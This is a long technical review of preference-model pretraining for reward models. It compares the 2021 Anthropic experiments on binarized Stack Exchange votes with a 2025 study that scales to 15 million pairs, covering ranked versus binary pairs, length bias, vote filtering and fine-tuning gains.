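The special end marker lets the network score the text once it is complete, which helps with endings like "so the proof is correct, apart from the last step". The marker may also reduce a conflict between the two loss terms. At an ordinary token, the network's internal representation has to help predict the next token, so computing the score there would make one representation serve both purposes. Nothing follows the marker, so the representation there can be used for the score alone. This second reason is an inference from how the two terms work.

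The learning rate fell by a factor of ten from each training stage to the next. Small updates make sense when a stage should add to what the network has learned without overwriting it, and the ablation shows that overwriting is a real risk. But a rate that suits a model with a trained scoring layer might be too low for the control, whose scoring layer starts from scratch. In that case, part of the measured gain would be due to the learning rate. Searching for the best rate separately in each arm would rule this out.

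Ensembling, which combines several preference models' scores for the same text, improved accuracy by only about 0.5%. If three models were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time. The small gain means that the models were mostly wrong on the same pairs. Some of those pairs probably have labels that no model could predict, because the person judging them could have chosen either text. On the others, the models share errors that training more of them in the same way won't fix.

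Anthropic kept most of this recipe. In 2022, Bai and colleagues put every preference model through the pretraining stage, with the same learning-rate reductions and end marker. Their choice suggests that researchers who had seen the original experiments trusted the method, but it adds no new evidence on whether the stage helps, because the study had no models without it for comparison.

### Noise and narrow tests

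Askell and colleagues reported no error bars and no repeated runs with different random seeds for these experiments. This omission matters more when the test sets and the gains are small. On a test of 1,000 pairs, a model with 70% accuracy has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way from sampling alone. Fine-tuning on 500 pairs adds more noise, since a different 500 would have produced a somewhat different model. A 2-point gap on a single task is therefore weak evidence.

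The averages across the seven tasks are more reliable. If each task had a test set of that size and the errors were independent, averaging would shrink the interval from 3 points to about 1. Random noise would also be unlikely to produce the observed pattern, in which small models show no visible gain and the gain grows with model size. So the claim that preference-model pretraining helps large models when labels are scarce looks sound. Finer claims, such as the exact position of the threshold or the order of the corpora on a particular task, are much less reliable.

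The bigger limitation is that each model was tested on the same kind of data it was fine-tuned on, either other summaries from the same collection or more examples from the same part of Ethics. This is the right way to measure how many labels a given task requires, but it doesn't measure how well a model handles requests unlike any the annotators saw, which matters more for an assistant. A model might reach a given accuracy with fewer labels and still fail in the same way on unfamiliar requests.

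Wang and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and also complained that the earlier work could use only 5,000 human preference samples because so little data existed at the time. The complaint about size seems slightly too harsh, because 5,000 pairs is only one of the two sample sizes in the summary, and the learning curves extend to larger ones. But it is broadly fair, since even tens of thousands of pairs are few by later standards, and only one of the tasks recorded human preferences between responses.

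### A replication with other models and more labels

The models from the 2021 experiments are no longer used, so it matters whether others can reproduce the gain. Wang and colleagues came closest to an independent replication. They fine-tuned models on three public preference sets: HelpSteer2 (the smallest), UltraFeedback and a large collection from the RLHFlow project. They started either from the ordinary language model or from one first trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, and tested the models on data from outside all three sets.

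Their tables list 18 accuracy scores for each model. The plain averages of the change in those scores are as follows.

| Fine-tuning set | Pairs | Average gain, 7 billion parameters | Average gain, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | About 7,000 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| UltraFeedback | About 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| RLHFlow | About 800,000 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

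The two main findings from 2021 reappear here. The gain is largest with the smallest fine-tuning set, and in that setting the larger model benefits more. Some individual gains are large. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, for example, the 72-billion-parameter model went from 60.8% to 69.3% on the code section of RM-Bench. When fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs, the same model got worse on 7 of the 18 scores, and its average gain of 0.3 points is too small to support strong conclusions.

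The smaller model follows the pattern only partly, since its gain is about the same at 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The three sets differ in content as well as size, so the rows don't form a single learning curve. A fair test would compare subsets of different sizes taken from one large set. The scores are also adjusted for length and formatting, unlike the 2021 accuracies.

Even so, the replication extends the 2021 result to larger fine-tuning sets. Askell and colleagues saw the gain shrink between 500 and 5,000 pairs, but in the replication it was still more than a point on outside benchmarks at 100,000. The gain probably lasted because fine-tuning data helps most on pairs that resemble it, and the outside benchmarks contain many that don't.

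### Accuracy and usefulness as a reward

Askell and colleagues measured only accuracy in these experiments. They did not train assistants against preference models with and without the pretraining stage, so the practical benefit was an extrapolation and could be smaller or larger than the gain in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling from 64 answers to each prompt. An AI judge rated the chosen answers on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval. For the 7-billion-parameter models, pretraining raised the Arena Hard score by 4.4 points after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, by 4.2 after UltraFeedback and by 2.2 after RLHFlow. These gains are larger than the average gains in accuracy and shrink less as the fine-tuning set grows. The Alpaca Eval results were weaker. With the largest fine-tuning set, pretraining lowered the score by 2.3 points, though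 this loss disappears when the benchmark corrects for answer length.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of pretraining. Its models learn to recognise whether two outputs came from the same language model, so this stage uses no votes. In the ablation, reward models that had only the fine-tuning were still competitive on tests of preference accuracy, but using them as the reward in reinforcement learning produced substantially worse assistants. One possible reason is that, during training, an assistant's outputs move away from the kind of text its reward model has seen, and a small fine-tuning set includes little of this new text. An accuracy test on familiar pairs wouldn't detect the problem.

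This isn't evidence for pretraining on votes, since the data were different, but it does suggest that the 2021 experiments used a measure that could miss a large part of the benefit. If so, a pretraining stage that adds a point or less in accuracy might still be worth running if the model will be used as a reward. Bai and colleagues could have tested this in 2022, when they trained assistants with reinforcement learning at scale, but all their preference models had been through the stage.

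## Ranked or binary pairs

The gains of 2021 came from binarized comparison pairs. Before pretraining, Askell and colleagues rewrote each pair so that the model never had to choose between two different answers. They found that binarized pairs usually transferred better to new tasks than the originals.

### The rewriting rule

A ranked pair records that people preferred text A to text B. Binarization replaces it with two pairs:

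- GOOD:A is better than BAD:A
- BAD:B is better than GOOD:B

Each new pair contains the same text under two different labels, and the model should score the version with the correct label higher. This doubles the number of Stack Exchange pairs from 5.8 million to 11.6 million.

Both new pairs are necessary. With the first one alone, a model could get every comparison right by preferring the word GOOD, whatever text followed it. With both, each label is in the preferred sample exactly half the time, so the model has to use the text.

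Wang and colleagues print a training example from Mathematics Stack Exchange. The question is whether every continuous function from the rational numbers to the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. One user answered "not in general", gave a counterexample, and got 16 upvotes. Another answered yes, under a condition, and got 6. If the asker accepted neither answer, the 2021 formula scores them 4 and 3, so they form a pair.

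| Form | Better text | Worse text |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Question with the 16-vote answer | Question with the 6-vote answer |
| Binarized, from the better answer | GOOD: question with the 16-vote answer | BAD: question with the 16-vote answer |
| Binarized, from the worse answer | BAD: question with the 6-vote answer | GOOD: question with the 6-vote answer |

After binarization, the two answers no longer appear together in a training pair. The model learns that one is good and the other is bad, but not directly that readers of this question preferred the counterexample. Each answer's label also depends on the answer it was compared with, but the training pair doesn't include that other answer. If the sampling had matched the 6-vote answer with a 1-vote answer instead, the same text would carry the label GOOD. Even if both answers to a question are excellent, one of them gets the label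 BAD.

### What the loss measures after binarization

The pairwise loss stays the same, but it now measures something else. Write g(x) for the score of GOOD:x minus the score of BAD:x. The two binarized pairs that come from "A over B" then contribute

loss = log(1 + exp(−g(A))) + log(1 + exp(g(B))).

This is the standard loss for a classifier that judges one text at a time, where g is the log-odds that the text is good. Binarization therefore turns a ranking problem into a classification problem.

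Binarization also doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Suppose A is the better answer, and the model scores GOOD:A at 1 and BAD:A at 0, but BAD:B at 6 and GOOD:B at 5. Both binarized pairs are in the right order, yet B outscores A under either label, so the loss on the ranked pair would be high. A model can therefore learn from binarized pairs to recognise a good answer without learning where that answer belongs on a single scale.

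Binary labels can still produce a graded order in g, through their frequency. If answers of a certain kind win 80% of their pairs, the value of g that minimises the loss is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. For answers that win 60% of the time, it is about 0.4. Because Askell and colleagues drew only one pair from each question, an answer normally gets a single label, and the model has to learn the gradation from similar answers to other questions.

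### Five points at 500 pairs, two at 5,000

Askell and colleagues pretrained models on either ranked or binary pairs and fine-tuned them on the same target tasks. On average, the models pretrained on binary pairs were about 5 points more accurate after 500 fine-tuning pairs, and about 2 points more accurate after 5,000. The difference varied considerably between tasks, so they relied on the mean.

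Some of the researchers were surprised that ranked data was not the better preparation, because a preference model is supposed to learn a score that ranks responses, much as a chess rating ranks players.

The average is large enough that it is unlikely to be pure noise, but the two arms differ in more than the form of the comparison. One difference is the amount of training. The binarized corpus has twice as many pairs, and the standard procedure was one pass through each corpus at a fixed batch size and learning rate. If the ranked runs also followed that procedure, the binary runs made twice as many updates from the same votes.

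Binarizing the corpus also changes the next-token term, because the better texts then include BAD:B. If the term is applied as described, it trains the network on the losing answers too, each preceded by a label that marks it as bad. This closely resembles the conditional training that Korbak and colleagues later used for text-generating models. Extra language modelling alone probably doesn't explain the benefit, since pretraining with only the next-token term did about as well as no extra stage, but combining it with the labels could matter.

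Binary pretraining may have helped partly because its format resembles that of most of the target tasks. Four of the seven (justice, deontology, virtue and commonsense morality) have yes-or-no labels, and Askell and colleagues turned these into pairs by attaching the right and the wrong label to the same text. Binarized pairs have almost the same format, except that the label comes at the beginning instead of the end. If this similarity helped, the advantage of binary pretraining should be larger on those four tasks than on summaries, HellaSwag and utilitarianism. The paper plots the difference for each task but doesn't discuss this split. The split matters in practice because the comparisons used to train an assistant resemble the summary comparisons.

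### The unscrambling hypothesis

Askell and colleagues came up with a different explanation after seeing the result. In their account, ranked pretraining teaches the model a definite order, which may be very different from the target task's. Fine-tuning then has to "unscramble" the old scores before the model can learn new ones. Binary pretraining produces less rigid scores, so fine-tuning has less to undo.

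For example, a model pretrained on forum votes might rank a witty answer above a thorough one, and a thorough one above a brief one. If the target task is judging summaries, the model should rank brief answers higher and witty ones lower. Correcting the ranking uses fine-tuning pairs that could otherwise teach the model something new.

To test the idea, they built a task with no language in it. They took 676 symbols, one for each ordered pair of capital letters, and gave them an arbitrary ranking. A text consisted of one symbol repeated several times, and the better text of each pair was the one whose symbol came earlier in the ranking. This was the target task. (They first tried five symbols, but the task was too easy to separate the models.)

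They then made four pretraining sets from scrambled copies of the ranking, with 10, 40, 160 and 640 random swaps. For a fifth, binary set, they labelled each symbol in the top half of the target ranking good and each symbol in the bottom half bad, using the GOOD and BAD format of the forum data. They pretrained a separate model on each set, fine-tuned them all on the target ranking, and added a control with no pretraining.

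The last two columns below are estimates rather than figures from the paper. They assume that each swap exchanges two symbols chosen at random from the whole list. For the binary set, the estimate assumes perfect knowledge of which half each symbol is in and a random guess between two symbols in the same half.

| Pretraining set | Swaps | Symbols that a swap touched | Pairs in the same order as the target |
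|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly scrambled | 10 | 3% | 98% |
| Moderately scrambled | 40 | 11% | 93% |
| Strongly scrambled | 160 | 38% | 77% |
| Very strongly scrambled | 640 | 85% | 55% |
| Binary | None | None | 75% |

The model needed more fine-tuning pairs as the pretraining ranking became more scrambled, and beyond a certain amount of scrambling, pretraining was worse than none. The binary set worked about as well as the moderately scrambled ranking, which made it better than a badly scrambled ranking but worse than a nearly correct one.

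The binary set puts an estimated 75% of pairs in the right order, about the same as the strongly scrambled ranking, yet it worked as well as a ranking that gets an estimated 93% right. The scrambled rankings put some pairs in the wrong order, whereas the binary set gives no order within each half, so fine-tuning can probably learn the missing order without having to correct errors.

The worst case also fits this explanation. After 640 swaps, the ranking is close to unrelated to the target, not opposed to it. If pretraining on an unrelated ranking neither helped nor hurt, the model should have done about as well as the control. It did worse, which suggests that overwriting memorised scores itself hurts performance.

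### Limits of the symbols experiment

The symbols in the toy task have no content, so the model can only memorise the position of each of the 676, and nothing it learns about one applies to another. Texts share features such as clarity, relevance and correctness, and a model that learned to recognise these from votes can use them even if the target task weighs them differently. Because the toy task leaves out this benefit of pretraining, it may exaggerate the harm from a mismatched ranking, and it can't show how large the effect is in language.

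The binary set also had an unfair advantage. Askell and colleagues made it from the target ranking itself, so its labels were never wrong, whereas binarized forum data carry over the forum's own tastes and errors. A closer analogy would be to binarize each scrambled ranking and test it against the ranked version of the same scramble, but they did not run that comparison. Their experiment shows that coarse, correct information can beat detailed, partly wrong information, but not that binarizing wrong information makes it less harmful.

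The toy experiment used a cruder rule than the forum data. It labelled each symbol by its half of the list, whereas binarization labels a text by whether it won its pair. Under the forum rule, the symbol in 100th place would beat 576 of the other 675 and be labelled GOOD in 85% of its pairs, while the symbol in 500th place would be labelled GOOD in 26%. With enough pairs, these frequencies would reveal the full ranking, so there would be an order to unscramble after all.

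The hypothesis remains plausible. Models pretrained on Stack Exchange votes in 2025 ranked 62% to 85% of benchmark pairs correctly before fine-tuning, which is roughly the range where the binary set did well in the toy experiment. The match is loose because noisy labels lower the benchmark figures and the toy experiment has no noise. But the practical case for binarization rests mainly on the 5-point and 2-point averages in the language experiments.

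### Binary tasks and binary pairs

Askell and colleagues (2021) found that preference models outperformed imitation on ranked tasks but not on binary ones. They also found that binary data worked better than ranked data for preference-model pretraining. These results may seem to conflict, but the first compares training methods and the second compares pretraining data.

| | Preference modelling against imitation | Binary against ranked pretraining |
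|---|---|---|
| What the experimenters varied | The training method | The form of the pretraining pairs |
| Meaning of "binary" | The target task has only right and wrong answers | Each pair compares a text with itself under two labels |
| Result | A clear gain on ranked tasks, almost none on binary tasks | Binary pairs usually transfer better |

In the comparison with imitation, "binary" describes tasks whose answers are either correct or incorrect. One of these tasks used about 500,000 Python functions from public code repositories, all with tests. Language models wrote new versions of each function, and the tests showed which versions were correct. One set of models learned to imitate the correct versions, and another learned to score them above the incorrect ones. When the models then had to pick the best of up to 100 new attempts, both methods found working code about equally often.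 They also did about equally well on Lambada, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage.

If all correct answers are equally good, a model can imitate all of them without any loss of quality. But when quality comes in degrees, imitation has to either use only the very best examples, which are few, or copy mediocre ones as well, while a preference model can learn from the whole range.

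This finding may depend on the amount of training data. Askell and colleagues noted that, in a recent experiment on mathematical word problems, a model that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones had done better than imitation. They suggested that the results differed because that experiment trained on only thousands of problems, while their own code models had already seen millions of Python files, which made imitation a much stronger baseline.

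The two results are compatible because a developer can pretrain on binarized forum pairs and then fine-tune on ranked pairs of summaries. The final task is still ranked, so preference modelling is worthwhile, and the binarized stage only prepares the network for it. Bai and colleagues summarised the earlier work in 2022 as showing that preference modelling "based on ranked comparisons scales better than many other techniques". That claim compares preference modelling with imitation and has no bearing on how to format a pretraining corpus.

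### Later uses of the word

By 2025, the meaning of "binary" had shifted enough to cause confusion. Wang and colleagues cite the 2021 finding that binary preference modelling outperforms rank modelling and say they keep the binary approach. However, their pairs are ranked pairs in the 2021 sense, because each one compares two different answers to the same post, and the training examples in their appendix have no GOOD or BAD label.

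They most likely used "binary" in its newer sense, in which a binary label is a choice between two responses. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe the classic pairwise model as one that accepts "binary feedback", meaning that either response 1 is better or response 2 is. They contrast this with graded feedback, which allows "slightly better" or a tie. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) also treats the preferred output in a pair as a simple binary label. In this sense, nearly all preference data are binary, including the ranked pairs that did worse in 2021.

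The meaning of "binarize" has also changed. In *RLCD* (2023), a study of training on model-generated preferences, it means replacing a probability, such as 60% for response A, with a hard choice of A. Each pair still contains two different responses, and the number of pairs does not double.

The gains in the 2025 scaling study came from ranked pairs, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that binarization helps. They do show that ranked pretraining can work well, at least with 15 million pairs and fine-tuning sets of 7,000 or more. This fits the 2021 results, in which the advantage of binary pairs had already fallen to 2 points at 5,000 fine-tuning pairs. The difference in format is another possible reason the pairwise loss needed the next-token term in 2021 but not in 2025.

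### Later evidence on binary labels

None of this later work repeats the 2021 comparison, which used the same votes as pretraining data in both forms. Two studies test the related question of whether a model trained to classify single responses can also rank them.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares two reward models in a controlled experiment on a toy dataset. One learned from pairs with the pairwise loss, and the other learned from single responses, taken from separate conversations and each labeled good or bad. Both then ranked the possible final responses in a conversation. The model that learned from pairs did better, but the gap shrank as training data grew and became marginal above 100,000 samples.

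This result agrees with the symbols experiment, where a ranked set close to the target beat the binary set. Here the training data and the test measured nearly the same preference, so the model had no conflicting ranking to unlearn, and direct comparisons did better. The result also suggests that binarization loses little when the corpus is large, and forum corpora hold millions of pairs. But the experiment didn't include later fine-tuning on a different task, so we can't tell from it whether binary labels transfer better.

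There is a mathematical reason to expect classifiers to rank reasonably well. For any two values a and b,

(1 + exp(−a)) × (1 + exp(b)) ≥ 1 + exp(b − a),

because multiplying out the left side gives everything on the right plus two positive terms. Take logarithms, with a = g(A) and b = g(B), and the left side becomes the loss on the two binarized pairs. The right side becomes the ranked loss that the model would have if g were its score. The binarized loss is therefore never smaller than the ranked one, and training that drives it close to zero must also put A above B.

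*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model needs to get the order of responses right, a property it calls order consistency, and that the pairwise loss is only one way to achieve this. As an alternative, it proposes minimising an upper bound with ordinary binary classifiers, and it compares approaches across more than 12,000 experimental setups.

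The two terms that the binarized loss adds in the inequality are small only if A scores well above zero and B well below, even when A already beats B comfortably. On a question with two excellent answers, the binarized loss pushes the runner-up's score below zero, while the ranked loss only pushes the two scores apart. A corpus that draws many of its pairs from strong answers would therefore suit ranked training better, unless the developer filters out pairs of similar quality.

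## The 2025 scaling study with 15 million pairs

Askell and colleagues wanted to know how many labels the pretraining stage saves. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues first tested whether a preference model, before any fine-tuning, keeps improving as it is trained on more votes, as a language model does with more text. They then compared fine-tuning with and without the pretraining stage, using label sets far larger than any that existed in 2021.

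### Three models and one pass through the votes

The study trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models, on about 15 million ranked pairs from Stack Exchange. The models have 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (1.5B, 7B and 72B). Each went through the pairs once, in batches of about 10,000, for a total of 1,536 updates.

The pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, close to the 34 billion that Anthropic's 2021 stage could have processed at most, so the training run was not much bigger than Anthropic's. It used 2.6 times as many Stack Exchange pairs, and its largest model had 72 billion parameters, compared with 52 billion for Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues' new contribution was to track the loss on 12 outside test sets as the number of training pairs grew.

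They also tried batches of 2,500 to 40,000 pairs on the 7B model and found that larger batches gave better results. But every run had 256 updates, so the run with the largest batches used 16 times as many pairs as the run with the smallest, and the extra data could explain the whole improvement.

### Where the test loss fell

Wang and colleagues sorted the 12 test sets by what makes one response better than the other.

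| Group | Test sets | Why the better response is better | Test loss as the votes increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Factual errors from RM-Bench, OffsetBias, LLMBar | The other response reads well but is wrong, off topic or incomplete | Fell for all three models |
| Objective | Six sets on mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions | Its answer is checkably correct | Fell on all six for 72B, weakly on two for 7B, on none for 1.5B |
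| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2, GPT-4's labels in RMB | A person or an AI judge preferred it | Soon levelled off, or rose |

They describe the falling curves as power laws. Under a power law, loss = a × N^(−b), where N is the number of training pairs, so each doubling of N cuts the loss by the same percentage. If b were 0.05, an invented value, one doubling would cut the loss by 3.4% and ten doublings by 29%. Progress is slow, but developers like power laws because they can estimate how much ten times more data would lower the loss before paying for it.

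The results on the objective sets depend heavily on model size. As the 7B model trained, its loss rose on two of the harder sets, a collection of programming tasks and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Wang and colleagues call the contrast with the 72B model an emergent phenomenon. A simpler description is that votes can teach a model to prefer correct answers, but a model that can't tell which science answer is correct can't apply that preference, and may judge answers by how they look instead.

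The results on the subjective sets are harder to explain, but faulty labels are part of the problem. Wang and colleagues print a Chatbot Arena pair about the false claim that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The visitor preferred a response that "proves" the claim over one with a valid counterexample. The preference model scored the bad proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76. This order is right, but it counts as an error because it contradicts the visitor's label, and the loss on the pair is 2.67. A model that scored both responses equally would have a loss of 0.69. As a model gets better at mathematics and more confident in its scores, pairs like this push its test loss up.

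Careless visitors can't be the whole explanation, though, because the loss also didn't fall on HelpSteer2, whose annotators were trained and followed written guidelines. Wang and colleagues suspect that people weigh qualities such as usefulness and brevity differently. On the page for the released model, Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the team explains that a subjective label averages many qualities, so a model can move closer to the annotators on some and further from them on others, and show no overall trend. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the team measured only one of these qualities, style.

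### Length and formatting

To measure how much a model relies on length, Wang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two yes-or-no variables go together. Here one variable is whether the first response in a pair is the longer one, and the other is whether the model prefers the first response. If n11 counts the pairs where both are true, n00 those where neither is, and n10 and n01 the mixed cases, then

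φ = (n11 × n00 − n10 × n01) / √((n11 + n10) × (n01 + n00) × (n11 + n01) × (n10 + n00)).

If voters preferred the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, and the longer response came first in half of the pairs, then n11 and n00 are 30, n10 and n01 are 20, and φ is (900 − 400)/2,500, or 0.2. If a model picked the longer response 70 times, its φ would be 0.4. In the real data, φ was also higher for the model than for the voters, and Wang and colleagues used this difference to measure how much the model exaggerated the voters' preference for length. The number of markdown symbols, which produce headings, bold text and bullet points, had a weaker effect.

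The model's early accuracy was 82% when the better answer was longer and 57% when it was shorter, which shows how strongly it favored longer answers. A model that looked only at length would score 100% and 0%, so this one was already using much more than length. Still, it picked the longer answer in 82% of the first group and 43% of the second. If the better answer were longer in 60% of all pairs, the model would pick the longer one in 66%, and its φ would be about 0.33, compared with 0.2 for the voters.

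Wang and colleagues then tested whether style explains the flat results on the subjective sets. For each test set, they fitted a regression that predicts the label from the model's score gap and the gaps in four style features: length, lists, headings and bold text. This adjusts every model as well as possible for the annotators' taste in style, so any remaining difference between models must come from something else. The adjustment changed the results little on HelpSteer2 but a lot on the sets labelled by Arena visitors and GPT-4. With it, the 72B model beat the 7B model on the subjective sets, except on GPT-4's labels, where it stayed slightly behind. Style therefore explains why the larger model had seemed no better, but it doesn't explain the missing effect of data, because the loss still didn't fall with more votes.

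A best-of-N test was more encouraging. Preference models with no fine-tuning chose among 256 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers to each prompt. As pretraining went on, they picked shorter answers. On Arena Hard, whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, results improved up to about 10 million pairs, and the 72B model clearly beat the 7B model. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge simply picks the better output "from a human perspective", the 72B model peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

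### The sudden drop near 12.6 million pairs

About 1,260 updates into the 72B run, the training loss suddenly dropped. The gradients, which set the direction and size of each update, spiked at the same time and then settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences.

Memorisation is an unlikely cause because the model saw each pair only once, so its training loss always measured performance on new pairs. But this event occurred once in a single run, and a change in the mix of incoming pairs could also produce a jump in the gradients and a lower loss. Repeating the run with the pairs in another order would test this.

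Their own later experiment gives the epiphany little support. They fine-tuned the 72B model from checkpoints saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Substantial gains had already appeared at 5 million, and after that the average on the objective sets kept rising while the other scores fluctuated. If the drop had marked a real change in what the model understood, the step from 10 to 15 million should stand out, and they don't report that it does. For a developer, the more useful finding is that a third of the corpus brought much of the benefit.

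### Noisy votes and filtering

Forum votes are sparse and noisy, so it is a little surprising that training on them scales at all. Qwen argues by analogy with language models. A model has to learn the general rules of language to predict the next word correctly 90% of the time, and it would have to learn something general about preferences to predict 90% of preference labels. But the analogy doesn't show that forum votes contain enough information for a model to reach 90%.

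Wang and colleagues at first expected to have to clean the votes. They scored the pairs with an existing 72B reward model and dropped those where its scores contradicted the votes. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% with the Quora data, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% with Stack Exchange. With 2 million Stack Exchange pairs and two different reward models as filters, no benchmark improved by more than 2.3 points.

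They then trained models on the discarded pairs alone, and these models did far worse than chance. On RewardBench, the one trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement was right 15.8% of the time, so reversing its choices would give 84.2%. They concluded that the discarded votes reflect genuine but opposite human preferences, and kept those votes in the corpus.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Even if the discarded votes were random, keeping only those that went against the reward model would produce a set in which every label is the opposite of the reward model's. A model trained on that set would learn the reverse of the reward model's preferences, whether the votes were noise or sincere disagreement. The decision not to filter still looks fine, since the bad labels made results on Stack Exchange only a point or two worse, and the filter would have pulled the preference model towards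 the preferences of an existing one.

### Fine-tuning with and without the stage

Wang and colleagues then ran the fine-tuning comparison with the 7B and 72B models and the three preference sets introduced earlier. HelpSteer2 covers five dimensions, but they used only helpfulness. UltraFeedback has four responses per question, and they took two pairs from each question, for about 100,000 pairs in total.

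The third set, RLHFlow, almost certainly has about 800,000 pairs, the figure given in the text, although the dataset name in the footnote contains "80K". Qwen also lists 800,000, and the parts of the RLHFlow training set that *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) itemises add up to 796,391.

If that is the same set, GPT-4 labelled much of the data, although Wang and colleagues call all three "human preference datasets". About 43% of the pairs would come from UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, and 12% would be Reddit votes from SHP. The RLHFlow model "without" the stage would therefore already have been trained on more than 90,000 pairs of forum votes. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain that they pooled open datasets because most open-source groups can't afford human feedback.

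Averaged over all 18 accuracy scores, the pretraining stage helped less as the fine-tuning set grew. The 72B results are split by type of test to show where the gains came from. Each figure is the difference in points between the averages with and without the stage, after the adjustment for style.

| Type of test | Number of scores | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 8 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
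| Adversarial | 3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective | 3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety | 4 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Most of the gain is on questions with a correct answer. Safety generally did not improve, and the 72B model scored lower on it with both of the larger sets. The 7B model gained about 2 points on safety with HelpSteer2 but not with UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues link the weak safety results to a change late in pretraining, when the models became warier of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

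With RLHFlow, the pretraining stage also lowered the 72B model's score on RM-Bench mathematics from 87.81% to 86.20%, and on detecting factual errors from 85.66% to 84.50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupts the simpler features the model learned from votes, so its final score ends up close to what the fine-tuning set alone would give.

Wang and colleagues report gains "exceeding 5% on many key subtasks", where 5% is a relative change. On RM-Bench code, the 72B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 went from 60.75% to 69.30%, a gain of 8.55 points or 14%. Across both models and all three sets, the pretraining stage raised the score by more than 5% in 18 of 108 comparisons and by more than 5 points in 8. Relative change can also understate a gain. The 7B model's score on RewardBench's reasoning section rose 9.6%, from 88.02% to 96.44%, but it made 70% fewer errors.

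Adjusting for style hides part of the benefit of pretraining. Without the adjustment, the 7B model's average gain roughly doubles, from 2.6 to 5.3 points with HelpSteer2, from 1.2 to 2.5 with UltraFeedback, and from 1.3 to 2.4 with RLHFlow. The results on detecting factual errors show why. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 alone, the 7B model was right 51.94% of the time, barely better than guessing, but the style adjustment raised that to 78.29%. The model could detect the errors, but its bias toward a certain style outweighed them. With pretraining, it reached 65.12% without the adjustment.

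The unadjusted figures seem more relevant for using the model as a reward, because the adjustment requires the benchmark's labels, which aren't available when scoring new text. The choice matters less for the 72B model, whose average gains are 3.7, 2.0 and 0.3 points without the adjustment and 3.3, 1.4 and 0.3 with it.

### Votes or more labels

A developer with 7,000 labels could either run the pretraining stage or get more labels. The same experiments allow a rough comparison of the two options. The table gives the unweighted average of the 18 style-adjusted scores.

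| Fine-tuning set | Pairs | 7B without the stage | 7B with it | 72B without the stage | 72B with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | About 7,000 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| UltraFeedback | About 100,000 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| RLHFlow | About 800,000 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

At 72B, switching the fine-tuning set from HelpSteer2 to UltraFeedback added 1.6 points, while pretraining added 3.3. The pretrained model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2's 7,000 labels beat the model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's 100,000 labels without pretraining on 16 of the 18 scores. Switching to RLHFlow, the largest label set, added 4.0 points, slightly more than pretraining on 15 million votes. Combining RLHFlow with pretraining added 4.3, hardly more than RLHFlow alone, which suggests that the 72B model learned much the same things from the votes and the labels. The overlap was smaller at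 7B.

Results varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. On PPE-Human, the 72B model scored higher with RLHFlow and no preference-model pretraining (68.14%) than with HelpSteer2 and pretraining (66.68%). On OffsetBias, where the wrong response is polished but flawed, it scored higher with HelpSteer2 and pretraining (89.76%) than with RLHFlow (87.89%). The model fine-tuned on RLHFlow, the larger dataset, was 10 points better on RM-Bench mathematics but 10 points worse on the harmlessness part of RMB, where it scored 60.47%.

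The three sets differ in who labelled them and what they cover, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how many labels the votes can replace. HelpSteer2's careful annotation may make 7,000 of its pairs as useful as many more from another source. The 15 million votes already exist, so using them adds only about 30 billion tokens of training. That is probably worthwhile for a group that can't get a dataset like RLHFlow in its own domain, but on these tests the stage looks optional for a group that already has 800,000 suitable pairs and a 72B model.

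### Why the pairwise loss alone was enough

Askell and colleagues had found that pretraining with the pairwise loss alone made models perform worse once they had enough fine-tuning data, yet Wang and colleagues used only that loss. More votes, broader tests and different starting models may account for part of the difference in results. The language models of 2021 were trained on 400 billion tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues describe trillions as routine today. Knowledge learned from that much text may be harder to erode.

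The length of the run may also matter, since a network that takes 1,536 small steps, each averaged over 10,000 pairs, has limited opportunity to drift from where it started. But Wang and colleagues got about the same results with learning rates from 1 to 10 millionths, so the size of the steps can't matter much.

The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. In the 2021 study, the benefit of the pairwise loss alone shrank as fine-tuning data grew, then turned negative. In the 2025 study the benefit shrank too, and with 800,000 pairs the 72B model got worse on 7 of the 18 scores. Both could be following the same trend, with the benefit turning negative at about a million pairs in 2025 instead of at thousands.

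Training on the pairwise loss may also have eroded the smaller model's scientific knowledge. Its loss on GPQA rose during pretraining, and its GPQA accuracy changed by less than a point after fine-tuning. However, a model that never had the knowledge would show the same results.

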